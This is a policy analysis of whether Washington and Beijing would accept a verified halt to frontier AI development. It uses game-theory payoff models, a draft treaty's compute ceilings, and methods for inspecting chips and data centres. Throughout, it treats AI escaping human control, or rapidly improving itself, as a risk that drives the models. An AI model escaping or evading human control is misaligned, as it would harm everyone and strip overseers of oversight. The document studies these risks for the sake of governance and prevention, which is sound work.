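The Associated Press favours the view that American companies are pursuing the frontier while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper, open models. AI Plus is the best evidence for this. Outsiders once went further and doubted that Beijing grasped what was at stake. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz as writing that China was "very much not acting" as if the stakes were high. He wrote that before DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and it would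 be a poor description of Xi's government now.

These views conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they describe different people. Some company heads want superintelligence but lack the computing power to take the lead, while the government mostly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and public offices. Since the government would be the one to sign an agreement, its aims matter more than Wu's. It has not yet had to choose between spreading the use of AI and advancing the frontier, because better models have helped with both.

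Beijing's priorities may also shift. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that Beijing loosens its control of technology companies when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The new rules and proposals of 2026, which came as Chinese models neared the frontier, fit that pattern. If the pattern holds, Beijing will become more willing to restrain its own companies as they catch up. But catching up would also give it more to lose from a stop.

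### What a stop would cost China

If China's leaders are racing to superintelligence, a stop at the frontier would deny them what they want most. They would agree to one only if they believed that they were likely to lose the race or that winning it would be dangerous.

How much a stop would disadvantage China, which is behind, depends on where negotiators set the limit. A freeze on each side's current models would make China's lag permanent. A common ceiling on training compute would disadvantage it much less. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the largest Chinese training runs could still grow about fivefold, while the Americans have already passed that level. Chinese companies would have less to distil once American models stopped improving, but they would also have a fixed target to catch up with.

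A stop would harm China least if its main aim is to spread AI through the economy. Factories and hospitals could go on finding new uses for existing models for years. Chinese companies, which compete largely on price, might even win customers from American rivals that could no longer offer a much better product. A government committed to AI Plus could accept a cap on training new frontier models far more easily than a cap on its data centres, because running AI across an entire economy takes enormous numbers of chips.

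## When each government would prefer a verified stop to a race

A government that stops gives up its chance of winning the race. How much it loses by stopping depends on how likely it thinks it is to win, and on how likely it thinks AI is to escape control, in which case neither side wins. Game theory can show what Xi and Trump would each have to believe to want a stop and to keep to one, but it can't predict what they will do.

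### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes and disputes one version of the case for racing: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." People who argue this way are describing a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the American research institute RAND in 1950. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. If stopping AI is like staying silent, each country will race even if both would prefer that neither did.

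In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to wait for the stag does best to wait too, and goes after a hare only if he fears the other will. The outcome is stable if both hunters cooperate or if both hunt alone. Governments in this position need good reason to trust each other, but neither wants to cheat a partner who is complying.

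The same two countries can be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equally matched countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x < 0.5 of arriving first. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also exposes both countries to a shared harm, such as loss of control. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the harm, and in an assurance game if the harm is larger.

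In this model, one of the two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence, so the model fits pacing better than a verified stop. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### A worked example

A model of a stop has to let both sides refrain from building the dangerous AI, and it should let one side be ahead. Let p be the chance that development ends in loss of control, and q be one side's chance of winning the race if it does not. That side values winning at W, losing to its rival at L, disaster at D and a verified stop at S. Racing is then worth

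(1 − p)(qW + (1 − q)L) + pD

and the side prefers a stop whenever S is higher than this.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. W is 100, L is −50, D is −200 and S is 0. The leading side has a 75 percent chance of winning and the trailing side 25 percent.

Even with no danger of disaster, a race would be worth −12.5 to the trailing side, because that side would probably lose, so it prefers a stop at any value of p. The same race would be worth 62.5 to the leading side, which prefers a stop only once p exceeds about 24 percent.

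Either side might still sign an agreement and then break it. A side that cheats alone and undetected will win unless its AI escapes control, so cheating is worth 100(1 − p) − 200p. This is more than a stop is worth when p is below one third. The table gives the payoffs for p below and above one third, rounded to whole numbers.

| Outcome | Leading side, p = 30% | Trailing side, p = 30% | Leading side, p = 40% | Trailing side, p = 40% |
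|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side races alone | 10 | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Both race | −16 | −69 | −43 | −88 |
| Only the other side races | −95 | −95 | −110 | −110 |

At 30 percent, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a stop to a race, but each would gain by racing alone. At 40 percent, they are in an assurance game, because racing alone is worse than stopping together. Below 24 percent, neither game applies, because the leading side prefers a race to a stop.

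Checks on compliance can sustain an agreement in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that when one side catches the other cheating, the race restarts with the original odds. At p = 30 percent, a successful cheat gains only 10, while a restarted race would leave the leading side worse off by 16 and the trailing side by 69. A chance of detection above about 38 percent is enough to deter the leading side, and above about 13 percent to deter the trailing side, which has more to lose from a race.

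On these numbers, China is easier to satisfy than the United States. It wants a stop whatever it thinks of the danger, and fairly weak checks would deter it from cheating. But this result depends on the assumptions.

### Changing the assumptions

Beijing may not expect to lose. If it gave itself a 50 percent chance of winning, it would want a stop only when p exceeded about 11 percent. Both governments might also expect to win. If each put its chances at 75 percent, neither would want a stop until p reached 24 percent. China might also dislike a stop that locked it into second place. If it valued such a stop at −20 instead of 0, even with a 25 percent chance of winning it would sign only if p was above 4 percent.

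The two governments may also disagree about p. If Washington put it at 5 percent, racing would be worth 49 to the leading side, and Washington would refuse to stop however frightened Beijing was. If Beijing put p at 5 percent, it would still sign, because it would still expect to lose the race. But successful cheating would be worth 85 to it, and deterring Beijing would take a detection chance of about 80 percent instead of 13. So a Chinese government that hardly feared loss of control might be happy to sign but hard to keep from cheating.

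A country developing AI alone could be more careful than one in a race. Suppose racing carries a 30 percent risk but developing alone carries only 10 percent. Cheating is then worth 70, and deterring it takes a detection chance of about 81 percent for the leading side and 50 percent for the trailing side. It is doubtful that a secret project would be safer, since it would have fewer people to check its work and a reason to hurry before anyone found it.

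A lower risk for lone developers also weakens the threat to restart the race. If China caught the United States cheating, restarting would be worth −69 to China, while letting the Americans carry on alone would be worth −65. China would do slightly better by staying stopped, so the Americans would have less reason to fear being caught. An agreement might need another penalty, such as trade sanctions.

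How bad a disaster would be matters as much as how likely it is. If D were −1,000 instead of −200, the leading side would prefer a stop once p exceeded about 6 percent. The threshold also falls to 6 percent if D stays at −200 but winning and losing both matter only a fifth as much. So people who doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the other have a reason to favour a stop even when the risk is fairly low. One is the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence.

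### How sure each side would need to be

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the same assumption makes racing extremely dangerous:

- A rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished.
- Losing control of something stronger than any army could destroy the country that built it.
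- Whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home.

They conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, and that checks could work even if they were "far from perfect".

In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If one side cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a government should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above one in nine.

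The worked example requires much more confidence that the other side is complying. At p = 40 percent, and with no way to detect and answer a violation, the leading side would need to be about 77 percent sure of the other's compliance, and the trailing side about 53 percent. The difference arises mostly because Katzke and Futerman treat a race as nearly as bad as being left behind. An American who thinks that losing to China would be far worse than racing against it could accept the rest of their argument and still demand strong verification.

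Deterrence also depends on how quickly cheating is detected. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar payoff model and notes that a cheat caught quickly has about an even chance in the race that follows, while one caught late may have built up a large lead. If the leading side in the worked example could raise its odds from 75 to 85 percent before anyone noticed, the chance of detection needed to deter it at p = 30 percent would rise from 38 to about 63 percent.

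### Why China might prefer a stop to pacing

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, competing teams choose how much care to take, and taking more care slows them down. The more hostile the teams are to each other, the more they skimp on safety to get ahead, which makes a disaster more likely.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to governments that choose between racing and a moratorium, and allows the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of winning. Depending on how far apart the countries are and how much they fear disaster, both pause, both race, they are in an assurance game, or the leading country pauses while the trailing one races to overtake it.

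In their model, the trailing country needs a stronger reason to pause than the leading one, the opposite of the worked example. Their settings for well-informed enemies in a winner-takes-all race include a 15 percent risk of disaster from racing. If the leading country also has a 75 percent chance of winning, it will match a rival's pause once the harm from an uncontrolled AI would be about 0.3 times the value of winning. The trailing country will match a pause only once that harm would be about 2.9 times the value of winning.

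The results differ because the race continues after a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. The pause makes development safer, but somebody still builds superintelligence, and the leading country is still the favourite to win. A trailing country that agrees to pause therefore gives up its best chance of overtaking. In the worked example, a stop ends the race, so the trailing country avoids a probable defeat.

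If pacing would only delay an American victory, Beijing could reasonably reject it and accept a verified stop, even though pacing looks like the smaller concession. A stop with an agreed restart date would fall between the two, and Beijing would presumably care a great deal about how far behind it would be on that date.

### How long a stop could last

A stop that both sides want at first may become harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) describes a trailing country that starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader halted, the trailing country would have less and less to learn from, so catching up would take 12 months instead of six.

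During a stop, however, both sides' computing power keeps growing. A country that broke the agreement after two years could close the same gap in under six months, leaving the other side less time to notice and respond. Both would therefore have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, they would find the monitoring worthwhile for almost 19 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start.

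The problem is worse between near equals. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would not start at the original monitoring cost. This is a reason for Washington to want a deal while China is still short of chips. It is also a reason to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use, because that growth drives Gan's clock.

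Gan's costs and payoffs are illustrative, and the cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the secrets inspectors might learn. A government worried about foreigners in its data centres would want to give up sooner.

Gan finds that a detection chance of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating at the start, close to the 38 percent for the leading side in the worked example. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of going undetected. A government that wants to be safe from cheating, not just to make it unprofitable on average, would want a much higher chance of detection.

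*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. When the danger is low, they always race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, even without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

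Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in their model because a developer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams take more risks when they know too much about one another's progress. The two results are compatible because knowing that a rival is just ahead encourages a team to take risks during a race, but both can hold back if each knows the other has stopped. Inspectors would ideally confirm that each side had stopped without revealing exactly how far it had got.

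Cooperation also gets harder as artificial general intelligence approaches. In a version of their model where countries choose again in every round, Abraham and colleagues found that each country can deter the other from accelerating by threatening to respond by accelerating permanently. The threat works best when the decisive breakthrough is unlikely in any given round, because both countries then expect many more rounds of ordinary profits from safer AI. If the next round may be the last, they have less to lose by cheating.

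### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed another way to restrain a race. Each country would threaten to sabotage or destroy its rival's data centres if the rival seemed about to achieve dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Neither government would have to trust the other or let in inspectors.

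The three also explain why governments that know the risks might race anyway. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the passage.

In the worked example, an official who dreads a Chinese victory this much would rate losing to the rival as no better than disaster, at −200. Because a race carries some risk of losing, a verified stop becomes more attractive to the leading side, which would now want one once p exceeded 11 percent. But misplaced trust also becomes more harmful. At p = 40 percent, the leading side would need to be about 87 percent sure that the other was complying, up from 77 percent.

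Sabotage may not deter anyone. If an attack only put a government that cheated back where it would have been had it complied, that government would have lost nothing by cheating. To deter, an attack has to do more damage than that, which also makes it more likely to start a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then it might be too late. Sabotage may be more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one.

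### The case for a lead over a stop

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the risk of losing control is a reason for the United States to race. In his view, a country that is well ahead, unlike one that is barely ahead, can "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down at the most dangerous moment to work on safety, and can then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Sarah Heck of Anthropic made the same point when she said that safety is impossible from second place.

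In the worked example, racing at a risk of p = 30 percent is worth −16 to the leading side, so it would prefer a stop. If it could use its lead to reduce the risk to 15 percent, racing would be worth 23, and it would be right to refuse a stop even if China would not cheat.

Gan's model partly supports Aschenbrenner. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months to work on safety, almost as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length. But a badly timed slowdown can increase the risk. A rule that capped the monthly risk from the leader's own AI raised the overall chance of catastrophe to 97 percent, because it slowed the leader most near the end, when a less careful rival could catch up.

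But in this model, the leader can wait alone for at most 12 months before its rival catches up. A joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent. That figure assumes that whichever country finishes first can then protect everyone from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance after the same pause is 79 percent, because safety research done during a pause helps little if the less careful country later builds its own superintelligence.

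Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They concede that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead, but they think a lead of that size would not be enough because nobody is on course to solve the safety problem in time. They estimate that even an agreement between the two countries would last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide.

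Katzke and Futerman raise a more basic difficulty, which is that an American lead large enough to allow a long pause would also be the most likely to provoke a war. China would expect to lose the race and might attack before the Americans finished. If China thought it could win, it would have less reason to attack, but the race would be too close for the Americans to slow down. This reasoning assumes that Chinese leaders believe superintelligence would be decisive, since otherwise they would not start a war over it.

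Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control, and that an American monopoly could create a dictator at home. A leading country can slow down, but its companies and politicians would have to choose to do so when they were close to winning.

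Stopping alone raises a different objection. Roussel and colleagues cite a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reasoning is correct. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they should build it. But a verified stop would be the better choice if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

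In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Resilience would help against hostile uses of AI, but it is less clear how a country could withstand an AI that nobody could control.

### What the two governments seem to believe

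Neither government is known to have published an estimate of p, or of its own chance of winning. Trump's public statements imply that he thinks p is very low and W very high. He has called the danger a hoax, and he wrote in September that the only protection needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Los Angeles Times reported. If he means it, Washington is in the position of the leading side with p below 24 percent, and would refuse a stop even if it were sure China would comply.

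His administration is less united than that suggests. Over the summer, officials alarmed by the newest models supported a loose federal framework for releasing them, and the president's team disagreed about whether to negotiate with China. Washington also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government convinced that the winner would take everything would be unlikely to do. Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

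Beijing's beliefs are harder to infer. Xi's warnings about loss of control suggest that he puts p above zero, but he has never indicated how high. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. If Chinese companies are distilling American models on the scale Washington alleges, that is consistent with either expecting to lose a race or hoping to catch up.

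Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly Western and mostly from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Biden's executive order on AI and the founding of the British and American AI safety institutes. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the trend among governments is weaker than Roussel and colleagues suggest.

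Public statements are also poor evidence because both governments have reasons to misstate the risks. A trailing country benefits from a stop whatever it believes about the danger, so Beijing would have reason to stress the risks even if it thought them small. A leading country that wants to keep going has reason to understate them. Better evidence would be a government holding back its own most capable developers, at a real loss to itself, when no agreement required it to. Neither government has clearly done this.

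If the worked example is roughly right about who stands to lose a race, a frightening accident could make Washington interested in a stop it would otherwise refuse. Beijing might already have wanted a stop, but the accident would give it a stronger reason not to cheat.

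## What a stop would forbid and how computing could be checked

Two governments have to agree on what counts as cheating before they can deter it. The most detailed attempt to define it is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt. In a 2026 version, they presented the treaty as an example of how governments could carry out the prohibition on superintelligence that Andrew Yao and tens of thousands of others had called for. Scher and colleagues don't expect either government to sign it soon, but it is specific enough to test.

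### The ceilings on training

The draft limits the total computing used to train a model. Limiting what models can do would be better, according to the draft, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing is a rough guide to danger, but inspectors can measure it.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
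| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The last rule mainly concerns models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had open weights. A treaty can't recall downloaded models, but it can forbid anyone to improve them much.

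The draft's main ceiling is far below the amount of computing developers already use. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much as the draft would allow. On the estimates given earlier, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 15 times the limit and SpaceXAI's Grok 4 about 500 times. The draft's ceiling would stop the leading developers in both countries, which a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would not.

Each side would keep the models it has. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty would give up the American lead, but it does not require American companies to share or retire their best models. In practice, the draft comes close to the freeze that Beijing has most reason to dislike.

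A stop would hold back AI Plus less, because people could keep using existing models. The draft also encourages specialised AI for medicine, industry and self-driving cars, some of which could exceed the ceiling with permission.

The draft assumed in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That assumption has become less plausible. By September 2026, Amodei was describing AI that did a growing share of the work of building its successors. If existing models can do useful AI research, a treaty has to control their use as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that limits on use are much harder to verify and would need more invasive checks.

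### Who would decide and inspect

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and every decision to act would need the consent of both. They could admit other powers later. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and pass everything it learned to both governments. Both governments would also run their own checks using their intelligence agencies.

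For a medium-sized training run, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and training data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing, so either could block a run in the other's country. The draft forbids inspectors to take data out of the building, but they could still remember useful methods they had read.

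A government that suspected a hidden project could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap in a treaty meant for governments that distrust each other. A veto would arouse suspicion, and inspectors would still have routine access to declared sites, but taking away the suspected government's vote would be simpler.

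### What would happen after a violation

A government that received a complaint would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation didn't satisfy the other side, the Council could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. These decisions would also need consensus, so the Council could punish a smaller country, but it could punish the United States or China only if that country agreed.

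The draft therefore lets each country act alone in an emergency. A member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could take the same actions against countries that had never signed.

This threat might be believable against a small country, but between Washington and Beijing it is open to the same doubts that Rendall and colleagues raised about sabotage without a treaty. A signed promise not to retaliate wouldn't do much to remove those doubts. If either country violated the agreement, the likelier penalty is that the other would start racing again.

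### How a stop could end

The draft treaty has no end date. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions only when researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to do the development. According to the proposal, this could take decades.

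A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It is hard to imagine either great power doing this. Other proposed options include kill switches that would let each country disable the other's clusters.

Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that neither side can switch off the other's chips. Each would then comply mainly to protect its reputation. A government that felt trapped would be more likely to cheat, so the agreement needs an exit both can accept.

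Finke looks for a condition for ending the stop that reflects the real danger, is easy to verify, leaves governments some freedom and has worked in earlier treaties. No candidate meets all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A long period without accidents proves little, because developers would have been running only the weaker systems the treaty allowed. Someone who wanted the stop to continue could also cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not want to let it decide.

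Finke's solution is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the ceiling. If the governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

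The two governments may struggle to agree on the conditions for ending a stop, because they may want one for different reasons. Finke wants the conditions to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If Beijing had signed mainly to prevent American dominance, a breakthrough in safety research would not make it more willing to let the Americans resume. Beijing would probably bargain as hard over these conditions as over the ceilings.

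### What the ceilings mean in chips

The draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that can perform 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training keeps a chip busy only part of the time, so a reasonable estimate is about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, one chip does about 10²¹ FLOP in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 960 chips for a month.

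Groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be kept in registered, monitored buildings. A group of 16 could stay unregistered, but it would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues calculate that the same 16 chips would need only two years. They assume that developers use 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, and keep the chips busy half the time. Together, these assumptions make each chip about two and a half times as productive.

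| Training run | 16 chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 16 chips, on the draft's assumptions | Chips needed for one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 days | 4 to 10 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 10 weeks | 39 to 96 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 2 years | 390 to 960 |

A treaty should be based on the faster figures, because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full and anyone cheating would use the fastest method available. Even so, two years is slow enough that an unregistered cluster would be a poor way to break the main ceiling.

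The ceiling on improving existing models is much weaker. An unregistered cluster could download an open-weight model and exceed 10²³ FLOP of further training in ten weeks to six months, and no inspector would have a reason to visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which most hobbyists can't afford but a company easily could. The draft acknowledges that the limit on unregistered clusters might have to fall to eight chips.

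At the other extreme, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three to seven hours. Training a model that quickly may not be practical, but inspecting a large site every few months would still not be enough, and the draft requires continuous monitoring.

### Why the ceilings would have to fall

Better algorithms let developers get the same results from less computing. The amount needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued during a stop, training that took 960 chips for a month at the start would take 320 a year later and about 36 after three years. In less than four years, 16 unregistered chips could complete the same training in a month.

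To keep the same AI out of reach, the ceiling would have to fall just as fast, from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²² after three years. The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

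This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is harder to police than chips. The technical body would test models built under the ceiling to see whether the permitted amounts of computing were producing more capable AI. Its head could lower the ceilings immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, both governments would have to agree to keep them lower, so either one could bring back a ceiling that had become too high.

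*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no fixed limit on computing is likely to work indefinitely. It presents verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread. Slowing chip production could gain more time, at a high cost. On this view, a stop lasting decades is much less plausible than one lasting a few years, unless the restrictions on research are very effective.

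### Counting chips and locating data centres

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

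China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories too. Beijing would object to treating Taiwan as a state, so the draft suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing.

Chips already in use are harder to count because there are millions of them and no central register. Governments would have to combine compulsory reporting with sales records, interviews and offers to buy chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times the number needed for a forbidden training run lasting one month. To comply, Beijing would have to declare chips that American law did not allow it to have. It might want an assurance that Washington would not use the list to punish Chinese companies.

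The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 chips and move it into a declared site. The more detailed timetable in an appendix is slower:

- Monitoring of clusters above 10,000 chips begins on the first day.
- Authorities find those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days.
- Finding the rest, down to 16 chips, takes two years.

The deadline in the text therefore looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. Once the register existed, governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

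Satellites help find the largest sites, which have big electrical substations and give off a lot of heat. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. It is unclear whether they can find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 is very difficult. The 960 chips in the calculation draw less than 0.7 megawatts before cooling, so a data centre just large enough to exceed the main ceiling in a month might escape notice.

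*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore advises governments to track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings. Inspectors would visit declared sites, check the identity of a random sample of chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that a register and chip counts could be ready in less than a year, and jointly guarded exits in less than two years. They estimated two to four years for chips that reveal their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer shows roughly how far the chip is from the server, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer.

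Counting chips reveals how many each country has and where it keeps them. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than what the chips are computing, though an enemy could use the locations to choose targets in a war. Location signals reveal less, because they can show that a chip is in a permitted region without giving its address.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would need evidence from inside the data centre to tell whether anyone was using them to train a new model.

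One way to check how a site used its computers is to repeat part of the work. The operator keeps a record of every job, including the code, the data and copies of the model at intermediate stages. Inspectors choose random segments, run them again on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. If the results match, the job was probably genuine. The inspectors then add up the hours the verified jobs took. The site passes if too few hours are left over for a forbidden run.

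Repeating the work would expose a developer's most valuable secrets, its code and its model's parameters. Baker and colleagues suggest a way for two hostile governments to share a computer safely. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the building, block radio signals and check everyone who left. Only a short answer, such as whether the job complied, would get out. They list building such a shared cluster among the unsolved problems, along with detecting records that a cheat has designed to pass the tests.

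Inspectors could check for large training runs without seeing any code if operators limited the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot only has to receive a question and send back text. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need verification soon, because it requires only small changes to existing equipment.

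Slowing the connections between groups of chips would not be enough to enforce the draft's ceiling, though. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in three to seven and a half months, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need a second method. Slow connections also hinder permitted work with images and video, and new training methods may need less communication between groups. The slow connections also wouldn't reveal what a running model was working on, so they wouldn't expose an existing AI doing research on its successor.

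Other methods rely on extra equipment. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed box and monitors its work. If someone forces the box open, the chip destroys itself. They estimated one to two years to develop the system and another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips. The processor could report only whether the chip was following the rules, but each government would worry that the other had hidden a way to spy through it or disable it.

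### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify a whole agreement on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat every layer in use.

| Layer | What it detects | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What code and data each chip used | Little, if the security holds | Early versions exist, but a state could probably break them |
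| Taps on the links between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Data passing between chips, unless the analysis is sealed | Needs development; the strongest form needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Chip use that declared work can't explain | Little from the sensors, but code and models when inspectors repeat work | Needs development and a shared trusted cluster |
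| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of a project | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Violations at declared or hidden sites | Potentially anything | Already in use; reliability unclear |

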